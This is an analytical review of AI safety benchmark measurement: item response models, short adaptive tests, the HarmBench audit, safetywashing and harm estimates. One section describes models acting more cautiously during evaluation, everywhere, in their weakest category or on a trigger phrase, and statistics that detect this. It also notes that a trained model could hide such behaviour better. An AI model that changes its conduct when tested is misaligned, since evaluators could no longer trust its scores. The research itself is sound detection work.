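WildJailbreak contains both harmful jailbreak prompts and harmless prompts that test for over-refusal. In Ai2's analysis, the harmful prompts were more closely associated with safety and the harmless ones with reasoning. This differs from the result for OR-Bench-Hard, where answering harmless requests was mostly the reverse of refusing harmful ones. Both results could be right, because answering a harmless request that looks dangerous takes willingness to answer and the ability to see that it is harmless.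 The mix of models and prompts determines which matters more for the scores.

The number of traits therefore depends on which tests and models the researchers include. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found one dominant factor in MultiJail, the multilingual set of harmful prompts. But a set of only harmful prompts can't reveal a separate tendency to refuse harmless ones. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026), which the next section covers, found more than one factor in HarmBench, which also contains only harmful prompts.

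### Short and adaptive tests

Once researchers know how difficult each item is and how sharply it separates models, they can leave out most of the items. In the item response formula, the information that an item gives about a model is

$$I = a^2 P(1-P)$$

where *a* is the item's discrimination and *P* is the model's chance of passing. The most informative items are those that the model has a 50% chance of passing. An item with a 95% chance gives only about a fifth as much information, while doubling the discrimination quadruples it.

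A fixed short test uses items that are informative for a wide range of models. An adaptive test chooses items for each model. It starts with a rough estimate of the model's ability, gives the model the most informative item at that level, updates the estimate after the verdict on its response, and repeats.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a fixed test of 25 items for each of their three factors. They chose the items using three quarters of the models and tested those items on the rest, repeating this for 20 random splits.

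| Factor | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

The errors appear to be on a scale from 0 to 1, which makes them about 4 to 7 percentage points. The team's blog post describes them as about 5% of a standard deviation, but a test with errors that small would reproduce the rankings almost perfectly. If two models' errors on the refusal test are independent, the typical error in the gap between them is about 6.6 points. The short test is therefore accurate enough to detect a large change during training, but not to rank models with similar scores.

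Together, the three tests use 75 items, less than 2% of the total. Many of the other items must also be informative, because random sets of the same size did only somewhat worse. Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026) therefore misread the result when it reported that less than 2% of the questions really distinguish the models.

Adaptive tests could be shorter still. Using about ten items per model, they estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18 to 34% less error than tests of ten random items. Their rank correlations with the full benchmarks were 0.92 to 0.94, and they cost 97 to 99% less to run. The advantage over random selection shrinks as tests get longer, and with 50 items, random selection was at least as accurate on five of the eight benchmarks.

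These savings depend on a careful fit. With so few models, some items look highly discriminating by chance. When the team split the models into two halves, the 25 HarmBench items that discriminated best in one half kept only 38% of their discrimination in the other. Adding prior assumptions that rule out extreme values raised this to 76%.

In *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026) ran similar tests on six benchmarks, with 29 to 82 models for each. They looked for the shortest adaptive test whose ranking correlated at 0.90 or higher with the full benchmark's.

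| Benchmark | All items | Adaptive items needed | Rank correlation for random items at that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIR-Bench 2024 | 5,694 | 6 | 0.73 |
| Anthropic's red-team dataset | 1,000 | 51 | 0.78 |
| HarmBench | 400 | 17 | 0.92 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100 | 20 | 0.75 |
| WMDP (biology) | 1,273 | 78 | 0.86 |
| SafetyBench | 11,435 | not reached with 3,000 | 0.97 (with 3,000) |

Both studies find that benchmarks can use far fewer items, but they differ on HarmBench, where Spagliardi and colleagues found that their selection method did no better than random sampling. On SafetyBench, a multiple-choice test, random selection reached 0.90 with about 556 items, while adaptive selection had not reached it with 3,000. Evaluators should therefore check that a selection method beats random sampling before using it.

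Two rankings can also differ in many places and still have a rank correlation of 0.90. Spagliardi and colleagues calculated the correlation on ten models at a time. If the first and second models swapped places, the third and fourth did the same, and so on down to the ninth and tenth, the correlation would still be 0.94.

The paper argues that item response models can also distinguish AI models whose raw scores are close to the maximum. On Anthropic's red-team dataset, 67 of 77 models scored above 0.95, but their estimated abilities ranged from 1.19 to 6.06. Much of this spread comes from the change of scale. Scores of 0.957 and 0.999 mean 43 and 1 unsafe responses out of 1,000, so the raw scores already separate those two models. Stretching the scale makes the gap easier to see, but it adds no evidence for distinguishing two models with one and two failures.

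Neither study shows that the full benchmarks are valid. A short test that reproduces a benchmark's ranking also reproduces the effects of the benchmark's judging errors and unbalanced choice of items. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that their short tests don't show whether a benchmark predicts safety in deployment. Spagliardi and colleagues warn that item parameters depend on which models were tested, so a test built on this year's models could be uninformative about next year's.

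A short test can be less valid than the original. AIR-Bench covers 314 categories of risk, and six items can cover at most six of them. Those six items may be enough to rank models by overall tendency to refuse, but they would probably miss a model that was generally safe but dangerously helpful in one category. A published test of 25 items would also be easier for developers to train against than a benchmark of thousands.

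### Detecting altered behaviour

Item response models also predict how likely an AI model at a given level is to pass each item, and large departures from the predicted pattern can be a warning sign. Suppose a test has five easy items, which a certain AI model should pass 90% of the time, and five hard ones, which it should pass 10% of the time. The probability that it passes all the easy items and fails all the hard ones is about 35%, while the probability of the reverse is one in ten billion, though both patterns give a score of 5 out of 10. In tests of people, examiners use *person-fit statistics* of this kind to look for cheating and careless answers.

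Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tried this on 196 HarmBench items by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every item, only to the model's weakest category of harm, or only when a trigger phrase appeared. The researchers call this *sandbagging*, which usually means deliberate underperformance, but here the instruction made the models refuse more, so they looked safer than they normally are.

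The team set the threshold so that the test would wrongly flag 10% of ordinary models. With about 30 runs of each kind, the test caught 90% of the runs in which the model changed only in its weakest category and 97% of those with a trigger phrase. It caught only 35% of the runs in which the model was cautious on every item, because the model then looked like a strict ordinary model.

Comparing a run with the model's past results can reveal this kind of change. The team re-estimated each model's ability from 40 items and flagged a run if the estimate had moved by more than the measurement error expected from a test of that length. This caught 84% of the runs in which the model was cautious throughout. Using both checks together caught 94 to 97% of runs across all three kinds. But the second check adds another chance of a false alarm, and the 10% false-alarm rate applies only to the person-fit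 test.

Even with a 10% false-positive rate, most flagged models can be honest if few models are faking. If 5 models out of 100 altered their behaviour and the person-fit test caught 90% of them, it would flag 4 or 5 of those models and 9 or 10 honest ones. A flag is therefore a reason to investigate a model rather than proof that something is wrong.

A similar comparison can show whether a company has changed the model behind its programming interface. A 40-item ability test could distinguish 99.5% of the 8,911 pairs among the 134 models. In each of the other 41 pairs, the two models had similar abilities but still got different verdicts on at least 284 items. The team therefore also tried to identify models by comparing their verdicts on individual items with stored verdicts. With 500 items per model, this method correctly matched 13 of 14 distinct models.

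This only works if the judge gives consistent verdicts. When the team tested services twice, the verdicts for a typical service differed on 2.8% of Do-Not-Answer items but on 25% of TruthfulQA items. One service's TruthfulQA verdicts differed on 33.6% of items after two months. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues conclude that its behaviour had changed, because their simulations for this comparison gave a difference of only 2.0%. The change looks smaller when compared with the typical 25%.

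In these experiments, models altered their behaviour only in response to instructions in a prompt. The team did not test whether its methods would catch a model trained to hide its behaviour. Such a model could vary its responses less conspicuously, particularly if its developer knew the published item parameters.

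## Whether one component measures one trait: the HarmBench audit

Sorting eight benchmarks into a few traits assumes that each one measures a single trait. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues used the item-by-item results that HELM Safety publishes to test whether the HarmBench score measures a single attribute, *harmful refusal*, which is a model's tendency to refuse dangerous or policy-violating requests.

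This attribute's name comes from the paper, not from HELM. The researchers chose the attribute because developers deliberately train models to refuse, so something real could produce the passes and failures. Google funded the work and employs three of the eight authors.

### One dataset does most of the separating

Four of HELM Safety's five datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests: HarmBench, SimpleSafetyTests, Anthropic's red-team dataset and the harmful prompts in XSTest. In release 1.17.0, the average pass rate was 67% on HarmBench and between 92% and 94% on each of the other three, where almost every model passed almost every item. Those three might still separate weaker models, but they provide little information about the current ones.

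Six models' results from the previous release, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Stanford's HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025), clearly show the effect on the headline score.

| Model | HarmBench | Other four datasets | HELM Safety average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.98 | 0.97 to 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.92 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.65 | 0.96 to 1.00 | 0.91 |
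| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.66 | 0.93 to 0.99 | 0.91 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.47 | 0.95 to 0.98 | 0.87 |
| Grok 4 | 0.40 | 0.92 to 0.97 | 0.84 |

HarmBench has a fifth of the weight but accounts for about 82% of the variance in these six averages. HELM Safety's ranking of models therefore depends largely on whatever HarmBench measures.

Stanford AIMS Lab marks HarmBench as saturated, along with Anthropic Red Team, SimpleSafetyTests and XSTest. That label fits the top of the table, where GPT-5 has almost no room to improve, but not the whole set of models.

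### The verdicts

HarmBench in this release has 400 items of three kinds. Direct items make a harmful request, contextual items place one inside a longer scenario, and copyright items ask the model to reproduce protected text. Two language models, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, grade each response on a five-point scale, and HELM averages their scores. Kaiyom and colleagues chose these judges partly because other models failed to grade some responses. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for example, graded only 73% of one weak model's HarmBench responses, mostly because it refused to grade the harmful ones.

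Stewart and colleagues counted a response as a pass only if both judges gave it the best possible mark, and as a failure otherwise. Two items dropped out under this rule, leaving 199 direct, 99 contextual and 100 copyright items. The team also excluded six of the leaderboard's 87 models because their data were incomplete. The remaining 81 models and 398 items give 32,238 verdicts.

### Several traits, or one trait and some harder items

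The sign of a second trait is a change in the models' ranking from one kind of item to another. A gap in pass rates, say 90% on direct items and 50% on copyright items, isn't evidence of two traits, because the copyright items could simply be harder.

Item response models can separate these two explanations because they estimate each item's difficulty along with the models' traits. A *multidimensional* item response model gives each AI model several traits instead of one. The probability that model *i* passes item *j* is

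$$P = \sigma\left(\sum_{k=1}^{d} a_{jk}(\theta_{ik}-b_{jk})\right)$$

where the trait level θ, difficulty *b* and slope *a* work as in the one-trait formula but now have a separate value for each trait *k*.

In an *exploratory* fit, every item can depend on every trait, and the software finds the pattern that fits best. In a *confirmatory* fit, the researchers decide in advance which items belong to which trait. Stewart and colleagues tried one confirmatory fit with three traits, for direct, contextual and copyright items, and another with seven, for HarmBench's subject categories, such as cybercrime and misinformation.

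More traits nearly always fit the existing data better, so the fair test is prediction. The team hid a random fifth of the verdicts, fitted each version to the rest, and checked its predictions for the hidden ones. It did this for five random splits. The measure is *log-loss*,

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\big[y_n \ln p_n + (1-y_n)\ln(1-p_n)\big]$$

where $p_n$ is the predicted chance of a pass and $y_n$ is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. Lower is better, and confident mistakes cost the most. Predicting 67% for every response would give about 0.63. Since $e^{-L}$ is the (geometric) average probability that the predictions gave to what actually happened, log-loss also converts into a more familiar percentage.

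| Version | Held-out log-loss | Average probability of the actual verdict |
|---|---|---|
| One trait, separate slope for each item | 0.470 | 63% |
| One trait, equal slopes (Rasch) | 0.330 | 72% |
| One trait, separate slopes and a floor | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten traits, exploratory | 0.282 to 0.287 | 75% |
| Three traits, by kind of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven traits, by subject | 0.255 | 77% |

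The floor in the third row is a minimum chance of passing an item, however low the model's trait. This is the best one-trait version, but the three-trait version beat it in all five splits, by between 0.060 and 0.067. The result held across twenty random starting points for the fit, and every three-trait fit beat every one-trait fit on the same split.

The data don't determine the number of traits. A seven-trait model predicts only slightly better than a three-trait model and has 324 more parameters, so Stewart and colleagues prefer three traits. The exploratory fits show no clear best number either.

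The first row is strange. Equal slopes are a special case of separate slopes, so the more flexible version should fit its training data at least as well as the Rasch version, but the published fit statistics imply that it fits much worse. Either the software stopped short of the best fit or its starting assumptions pulled the estimates away from it. The main result still holds, because Stewart and colleagues compare three traits with the 0.322 version and the same gap appears when every version has equal slopes (0.330 for one trait, 0.263 for three). But the table compares the fits the software found, which may not be the best each version could do.

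A single trait also predicts responses quite well. Stanford AIMS Lab fitted the one-trait Rasch version to the same release and reports a held-out AUC of 0.924. This means that, given a random passing response and a random failing one, the fit assigns the passing response a higher probability of passing about 92% of the time. The result suggests that the extra traits refine a ranking that a single trait already gets roughly right. It doesn't show that there is only one trait, because some of the AUC comes just from knowing which items are hard.

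### How much of this is copyright

The estimated traits for direct and contextual items correlate at 0.785. The copyright trait correlates less strongly with both, at 0.451 for direct items and 0.603 for contextual ones. In the seven-trait version, copyright is also the least related to the other subjects.

Stewart and colleagues offer a plausible reason. Whether a model reproduces a protected text depends mostly on whether it memorised the text in training. A model that never learned a song can't recite it, so it can pass the item without any inclination to refuse. Inability wouldn't explain a pass on a harassment item, because almost any chatbot can write that kind of text. The team didn't test this explanation. One test would be whether the models that pass copyright items can complete the same texts when nothing in the prompt invites a refusal.

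A score that combines the two behaviours can hide large differences between models. Suppose one model refuses all 300 harmful requests but recites all 100 protected texts, while another refuses 200 of the harmful requests and recites nothing. Both score 0.75, although the second helps with a third of the harmful requests.

To see whether copyright explained the whole result, the team removed those items and compared a single trait with two, one for direct requests and one for contextual requests. Two traits did better in all five splits, but only by 0.278 to 0.293, which raises the average probability of the actual verdict from about 75% to 76%. On the full set, three traits had raised it from 72% to 77%.

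Subtracting one gain from the other would not give copyright's share, because the comparison without copyright uses new splits and a different baseline, the one-trait model with separate slopes and no floor. That model fitted very badly on the full set. It does far better without copyright, but there is no Rasch or floor version for the smaller set, so 0.293 may not be the best a one-trait model can do. If a one-trait model can do better, the advantage of two traits is smaller than it looks. A cleaner test would keep all 398 items and the original splits, and compare a three-trait model with a two-trait model that has one trait for copyright and one for everything else.

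I think this is good evidence that HarmBench mixes copyright with something else, but weak evidence that the other part is two traits. Stewart and colleagues also say the remaining gap doesn't establish two distinct constructs. Contextual items come with longer passages, for instance, so the difference could partly reflect how well models read.

Their conclusion that they could not find harmful refusal in HELM Safety goes further than their results support. The results show that the HarmBench score doesn't isolate such an attribute, but they don't establish whether the attribute exists. The correlation of 0.785 between direct and contextual items is about what one would expect if a general tendency to refuse influenced both, along with some factors specific to each.

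This also matters for the study of eight benchmarks, which fitted one trait to HarmBench. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used 296 items, 196 of them direct requests, so they apparently left out the copyright items. If so, a single trait was a reasonable simplification. Spagliardi and colleagues fitted one "latent safety ability" to all 400 items. Mixing the copyright items with the others may partly explain why the items they chose did no better than a random selection on HarmBench.

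### When an item favours one developer's models

If the verdicts depend only on a model's tendency to refuse harmful requests, two models with the same tendency should have the same chance of passing any given item, whoever built them. When they don't, the item shows *differential item functioning* (DIF). School examiners check for DIF to find questions that are harder for one group of pupils than for equally able pupils from another.

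In an invented example, developers K and L have twelve models each. The tester first sorts the models into a lower and an upper band by overall tendency to refuse.

| | Item 1, K | Item 1, L | Item 2, K | Item 2, L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower band | 3 of 9 pass | 1 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| Upper band | 2 of 3 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 3 | 8 of 9 |
| All models | 5 of 12 | 7 of 12 | 9 of 12 | 9 of 12 |

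L's models pass item 1 more often, but only because more of them are in the upper band. Within each band the rates are equal, so there is no DIF. On item 2, the totals are identical, yet K's models do better in both bands. The Mantel-Haenszel method combines the bands into one odds ratio:

$$\hat{\alpha} = \frac{\sum_s A_s D_s / N_s}{\sum_s B_s C_s / N_s}$$

In band *s*, $A_s$ and $B_s$ are K's passes and failures, $C_s$ and $D_s$ are L's, and $N_s$ is the number of models. The ratio is 1 for item 1 and 5 for item 2, so K's models have about five times the odds of passing item 2 that comparable L models do.

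Stewart and colleagues used three bands to compare 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic, the only developers with at least eight models that they treated as a group. To decide how large a ratio had to be for an item to be flagged, they simulated 5,000 sets of verdicts in which the developer made no difference and recorded the most extreme ratio in each set. They flagged an item only if its ratio exceeded 95% of those extremes.

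The audit flagged 13 items when it matched models on the single HarmBench score, but only one when it matched them separately on direct, contextual and copyright items. A second method, a logistic regression that doesn't divide models into bands, flagged 17 items with the single score and two with the separate scores.

Matching models on a single total score can produce such flags. For example, two models may have the same total even though one loses most of its points on copyright and the other on direct requests. Copyright items then look unusually hard for the first model, and direct items look unusually hard for the second. If each pattern is typical of one developer, many items will appear to favour one developer over the other. Matching within each kind of request removes this effect.

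That doesn't prove that the developers' models behave alike. The team matches models using scores on the same items it is testing, which can hide a real difference. If one developer's models were better at every contextual item, they would get higher contextual scores, and the team would compare them with the other developer's best models, so no single item would stand out.

The strict cut-off also misses smaller differences. Under a looser rule with a 5% false-alarm rate per item, 94 of the 398 items differed between the developers when models were matched on the single score. When they were matched within kinds of request, 50 still differed, compared with about 20 expected by chance. Under the strict rule, two cybercrime items were still flagged when models were matched by subject instead. Some real differences between OpenAI and Anthropic models therefore probably remain, unless similarity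 among models from the same developer inflated the counts.

DIF is separate from how safe each group is on average. Closed models passed 78% of items and open-weight models passed 51%, but the strict rule flagged no items for DIF between the two groups.

### Eighty-one related models

Psychometricians developed these methods for tests that many people take independently. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) points out that long tests are easy to run on language models, but psychometric modelling also needs many test-takers.

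The sample of 81 models is small, and many of them are closely related. DeepSeek R1 appears once with its reasoning visible and once with it hidden. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 each appear with and without extended thinking, and there are three versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo from 2023 and 2024. A training quirk that affects one of these models probably affects its other versions too.

The simulated verdicts assume that models are independent once matched. If models from the same developer are still correlated with each other on an item, the true false-alarm rate could be well above 5%. With a correlation of 0.3, the earlier correction for related items implies that 11 Anthropic models provide about as much information as 11 / (1 + 10 × 0.3), or roughly three, independent models. The 21 OpenAI models also provide about as much information as three.

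Related models affect the prediction test too. The team hid individual verdicts, not whole models, so the fit could use a model's other answers and related models' answers to the same item. The five splits also reuse the same 81 models. Their close agreement shows that the result doesn't depend on which verdicts the team hid, but it doesn't show how the result would change with other models. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a harder test when they compared numbers of traits across benchmarks, because they held out whole models.

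Botter, a co-author of the audit, set out eight open problems in the psychometrics of language-model benchmarks in a separate 2026 article. The audit cites the article's point that good predictions don't guarantee accurate estimates of the items' properties when models are few and share ancestry. This is one reason the team used passes and failures instead of all five grades, which would have needed more estimates per item. The audit also cites the article's point that nobody has established how to choose reference items or calculate uncertainty for DIF in groups this small. Stewart and colleagues accept that these problems also affect their simpler methods.

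The strict pass rule could also affect the results, because it treats a response that one judge marked slightly below perfect the same as full compliance with a request for a weapon. If the judges tend to withhold the top mark from one kind of item, or from one developer's style of refusal, the rule counts those responses as failures. Repeating the analysis with a more lenient cut-off, or comparing the verdicts with human ones, would show how much the results depend on the rule.

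Finally, the result applies to HELM's version of HarmBench, which sends each request unaltered. The original benchmark wraps requests in 16 kinds of attack and uses its own classifier as the judge. Attacks can change how models rank, as Kaiyom and colleagues found when they added text designed to break through safeguards. GPT-4 Turbo fell from 0.90 to 0.60, below GPT-4o mini, which fell only from 0.85 to 0.77. A version with attacks might therefore need an additional trait to explain its scores.

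The evidence also covers one benchmark at one date. GPT-5.1, from November 2025, is among the newest models in the set. HELM's software entered maintenance mode on 1 June 2026, according to Stanford CRFM's *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models (HELM)*, so this leaderboard may not be suitable for repeating the audit on newer models.

### The reply that HarmBench is an index

A defender of the score could accept all of this and reply that HarmBench is a formative index. Its builders collected harmful things a model might do, and the score measures how many of them the model avoided.

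This fits the account in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, which describes most benchmarks as attempts at a representative sample of tasks, whereas modern educational tests assume that a trait causes the answers. The paper considers both approaches legitimate but points out that no set of items, however large, can be proved to represent everything it is supposed to cover.

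Stewart and colleagues largely agree that a mixed score can rank overall safety well enough for some purposes. But it can't show that a higher-scoring model is better at refusing harmful requests, because the model's lead could come from the copyright part of the score.

The formative reading also raises the question of how much each topic should count. Copyright makes up a quarter of HarmBench because 100 of the 400 items are about it, and harassment makes up about 6% because 25 items are. Someone who considers reciting lyrics a minor fault has no reason to accept those proportions, and a publisher worried about lawsuits might want more copyright items. HELM already publishes the verdict on every item, so it could report direct, contextual and copyright results separately without running new tests.

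## Whether a higher score means safer behaviour outside the test

Even if HELM reported HarmBench's three kinds of request separately, and each score measured a single trait, a buyer wouldn't know whether models with higher scores do less harm in use. The scores might mostly reflect general capability, or they might measure a real tendency that doesn't carry over to other settings.

### Safety scores and general capability

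*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested the discriminant validity of safety benchmarks by checking how closely scores on each one tracked general capability. Most of the team worked at the Center for AI Safety, which publishes the Risk Index.

They collected the scores of 26 chat models on twelve capability benchmarks and standardised them. The first component from a principal component analysis captured 70.8% of the variance. If $B_{ik}$ is model *i*'s standardised score on benchmark *k* and $v_k$ is that benchmark's weight in the component, the model's capability score is

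$$c_i = \sum_{k=1}^{12} B_{ik}\,v_k$$

(The ECI could serve the same purpose for newer models.) Finally, Ren and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these capability scores and each safety benchmark, scored so that higher means safer. They called any correlation below 0.40 low. For comparison, the capability benchmarks correlated with each other at 0.675 on average.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
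|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| BBQ, unambiguous questions | social bias | 0.77 |
| Discrim-Eval | equal treatment in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
| HarmBench with human-written jailbreaks | resisting attacks | −0.31 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | social bias | −0.37 |
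| Sycophancy | not just repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biology | lacking dangerous knowledge | −0.88 |

About half of the safety benchmarks tracked capability closely. A developer could therefore train a larger model and advertise the resulting rise in these scores as progress on safety, which the paper calls *safetywashing*.

The two BBQ results may help explain why Ai2 found that BBQ scores correlated with reasoning, because the text of an unambiguous question contains the answer.

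The choice of formula can also make a difference. *Calibration* is how well a model's stated confidence matches its accuracy. If the model is right a share $p_c$ of the time when it states confidence *c*, a common measure called the Brier score splits into two parts:

$$\text{Brier} = \mathbb{E}\big[(p_c-c)^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]$$

Only the first part of the Brier score measures calibration. Suppose one model always gives 60% confidence and is right 60% of the time, while another always gives 99% and is right 90% of the time. The first is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. The second is overconfident but has a better Brier score of 0.098 (lower is better). Across chat models, accuracy had a correlation of 0.955 with the Brier score but only 0.20 with a measure based on the first part alone.

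### Why the correlation may not matter

If TruthfulQA scores rise with capability, the more capable models may still be more truthful. A hospital that wants a model that doesn't repeat medical misconceptions has no reason to care whether the improvement came from safety research or a larger training run. The correlation with capability mainly undermines the developer's claim to have made progress on safety beyond what a larger model would have brought.

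Ren and colleagues accept part of this. If a real safety property tracks capability, they expect it to improve as models do, and they conclude that researchers should concentrate on problems that will remain. They also point out that a low correlation with capability doesn't make a benchmark good.

The correlations don't establish that capability causes the scores either, because developers with the most computing power may also do the most safety training. The models ranged from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters to large ones such as Mixtral 8x22B, and such a wide range tends to strengthen correlations. The link could be much weaker among the few leading models a buyer is likely to compare.

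### Capability and safety in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 finds weaker and less consistent links, although it uses different tests. *PropensityBench* (2025) measured how inclined models are to misuse dangerous capabilities when acting as agents. It found a correlation of about 0.10 between models' safety and their Elo ratings from users' votes.

*HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which tests how models apply human rights to people's lives, scores capability and harm separately for 15 models. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 points higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 points lower on avoiding harm. GPT-6.1-sol scored 1.06 points higher than Kimi-K2.6 on capability and barely higher on avoiding harm.

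*LPS-Bench* (2026), by contrast, found that among agents that operate a computer over many steps, more capable models tended to act more safely, especially among proprietary models. But the analysis leaves out runs in which the agent failed at the task, so it covers only runs with a clear safe or unsafe verdict.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), Wang, Han and colleagues made the most detailed comparison, measuring capability with two knowledge tests, MMLU and GPQA. They started with models from 2024 and 2025 and later added more.

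| Outcome | Correlation with capability, first set | After adding models |
|---|---|---|
| Completing retail service tasks | 0.60 (20 models) | not repeated |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 (21 models) | −0.16 (40 models) |
| Refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks | 0.08 (21 models) | 0.34 (41 models) |

Both changes could be due to chance. The developer seemed to matter more than capability. After Wang and colleagues adjusted for capability, differences between developers accounted for about 34% of the variation in models' ranks on blackmail and leaks, and 57% on jailbreaks. These estimates are rough because some developers contributed only three or four models.

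Correlations between safety benchmarks can be very misleading when the sample of models is small. Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between two agent-safety benchmarks across seven models and interpreted it as a trade-off, but the correlation was 0.02 across 18 models. When they drew random groups of seven from the 18, a quarter of the groups had a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction.

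A weak model can also look safe because it is incompetent. AgentHarm gives agents harmful tasks and scores how much of each one they complete, so a failed attempt counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B had the best score of the 18 models, 0.89, but was one of the weakest on GPQA. HarmBench's copyright items may have the same problem, since a model can pass them by not knowing the text.

### What 210 safety benchmarks test

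*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and compared them with the way engineers assess risk. Of these, 170 (81%) test only risks that researchers already understand, using triggers chosen in advance. Another 33 look for new examples of expected problems, for instance by generating fresh jailbreaks automatically. Five apply known machine-learning problems that safety tests usually overlook, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data. Only two look for unexpected kinds of failure.

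In 166 benchmarks (79%), the main or only result is a proportion of passes and failures. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and 14 of those give a principled reason for the levels. One researcher coded the benchmarks and another checked the coding. The team treats the counts as approximate.

Leaderboards explain part of the 81%, because scores are easy to compare when every model gets the same prompts, whereas a search for new failures tests each model differently. But a high score on a fixed set of prompts is evidence only about failures that the builders anticipated.

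### From a refusal rate to real harm

A refusal rate is several steps away from harm. The builder writes prompts to represent a danger, a judge reduces each reply to a verdict, and the publisher averages the verdicts. For harm to occur in use, someone has to make a dangerous request, the model has to comply, and the reply has to contribute to an injury or loss. Yu and colleagues combine these steps in a simple formula:

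$$\text{expected harm} = \text{failure rate} \times \text{exposure} \times \text{severity}$$

A benchmark usually reports only the failure rate. In the invented example below, a test has 1,000 prompts, 500 of each kind, and both models fail 2% of the prompts.

| Kind of request | Requests in use | Harm per failure | Model A fails | Model B fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing insults | 10,000 | 1 | 4% | 0% |
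| Dangerous medical advice | 1,000 | 50 | 0% | 4% |

Models A and B have the same score, but in use A fails 400 times and causes 400 units of harm, while B fails 40 times and causes 2,000 units.

Some topics also come up much more often than others in real use. Yu and colleagues took refusal rates from AIR-Bench and used WildChat, a collection of about a million interactions between people and chatbots, to estimate how often each topic comes up. GPT-4 Turbo refused 65% of the prompts about sexual content and 68% of those about violence and extremism. But sexual content came up in 5.9% of WildChat interactions, and violence or extremism in 0.8%. Counting each prompt the model didn't refuse as a failure, and multiplying the failure rates by these shares, gives about 21 failures per 1,000 interactions for sexual content and 2.5 for violence and extremism.

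Yu and colleagues say that this adjustment preserves the ranking of models, which is true within one topic but not necessarily across several. GPT-4 Turbo refused slightly more of AIR-Bench overall than Llama 3 8B (71.9% against 70.9%). But adding up the expected failures in the four topics for which the paper gives exposure figures yields about 23 per 1,000 interactions for GPT-4 Turbo and 14 for Llama 3 8B. This calculation assumes that models refuse real requests as often as test prompts on the same topic. Many real requests are probably milder, so the totals are less reliable than the conclusion that exposure can reverse a ranking.

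Severity is harder to estimate. To show what it would involve, Yu and colleagues follow copyright failures through to a platform's expected legal costs. They use these figures:

- Under human-written jailbreaks, GPT-4 Turbo fails 0.6% of HarmBench's copyright items.
- About 1% of queries use a known jailbreak pattern.
- Roughly 0.2% of infringements lead to a lawsuit.
- A medium-sized platform gets 3.65 million queries a year.
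- A typical award of damages is $31,591.

The product is about $14,000 a year, which the paper rounds to the nearest power of ten, $10,000. But the typical award is an average on a logarithmic scale, which gives little weight to rare, very large awards. If awards form a bell curve on that scale, as the paper's cut-offs suggest, their ordinary average is about 13 times as high, and the expected cost rises to around $180,000. The figure for jailbreaks is also a stand-in, because nobody knows what share of them involve copyright. The benchmark result is the best-measured number in the calculation, but knowing it does little to narrow the estimate of the final cost.

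Yu and colleagues also estimated the potential burden from chatbots' mental-health advice to American teenagers. In scenarios about suicide attempts, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5 each fell below a "good" standard 12.5% of the time. The team multiplied estimated use by the severity of each scenario and by how far the replies fell short. The resulting potential burden was about 14 times higher for GPT-5.6 Sol than for Claude Sonnet 5.

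GPT-5.6 Sol's larger burden comes entirely from having more conversations. It has an estimated 46,200 relevant conversations a month, about 20 times Claude Sonnet 5's 2,300. The burden per conversation is about 0.34 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.52 for Claude Sonnet 5, so Claude did worse per conversation despite the equal failure rates. A health authority deciding where to intervene first would want the total, while a parent choosing a chatbot would want the figure per conversation. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that neither figure is a count of injured people.

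### Do scores predict later behaviour?

We found no study that scored models at release and then measured the harm they caused in use, although one may exist. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues argue that consequential safety claims need evidence of predictive validity, and that safety evaluation has "barely scratched the surface" of this work.

Such a study would be difficult. Developers often fix the problems a test exposes, which weakens the link between a score and later behaviour even if the test was accurate. Companies also record incidents differently, and there are few models to compare. Wang and colleagues calculate that their own analysis, with about 20 models, could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more.

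That analysis is the closest substitute, because it compares agent-safety benchmarks with separate tests of behaviour. Across 19 models, after adjusting for capability, AgentHarm scores correlated at 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97) with refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks. Since both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, this is good evidence that a score can carry over to a different format. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of harm, because AgentHarm scores correlated at only 0.13 with avoiding blackmail and leaks.

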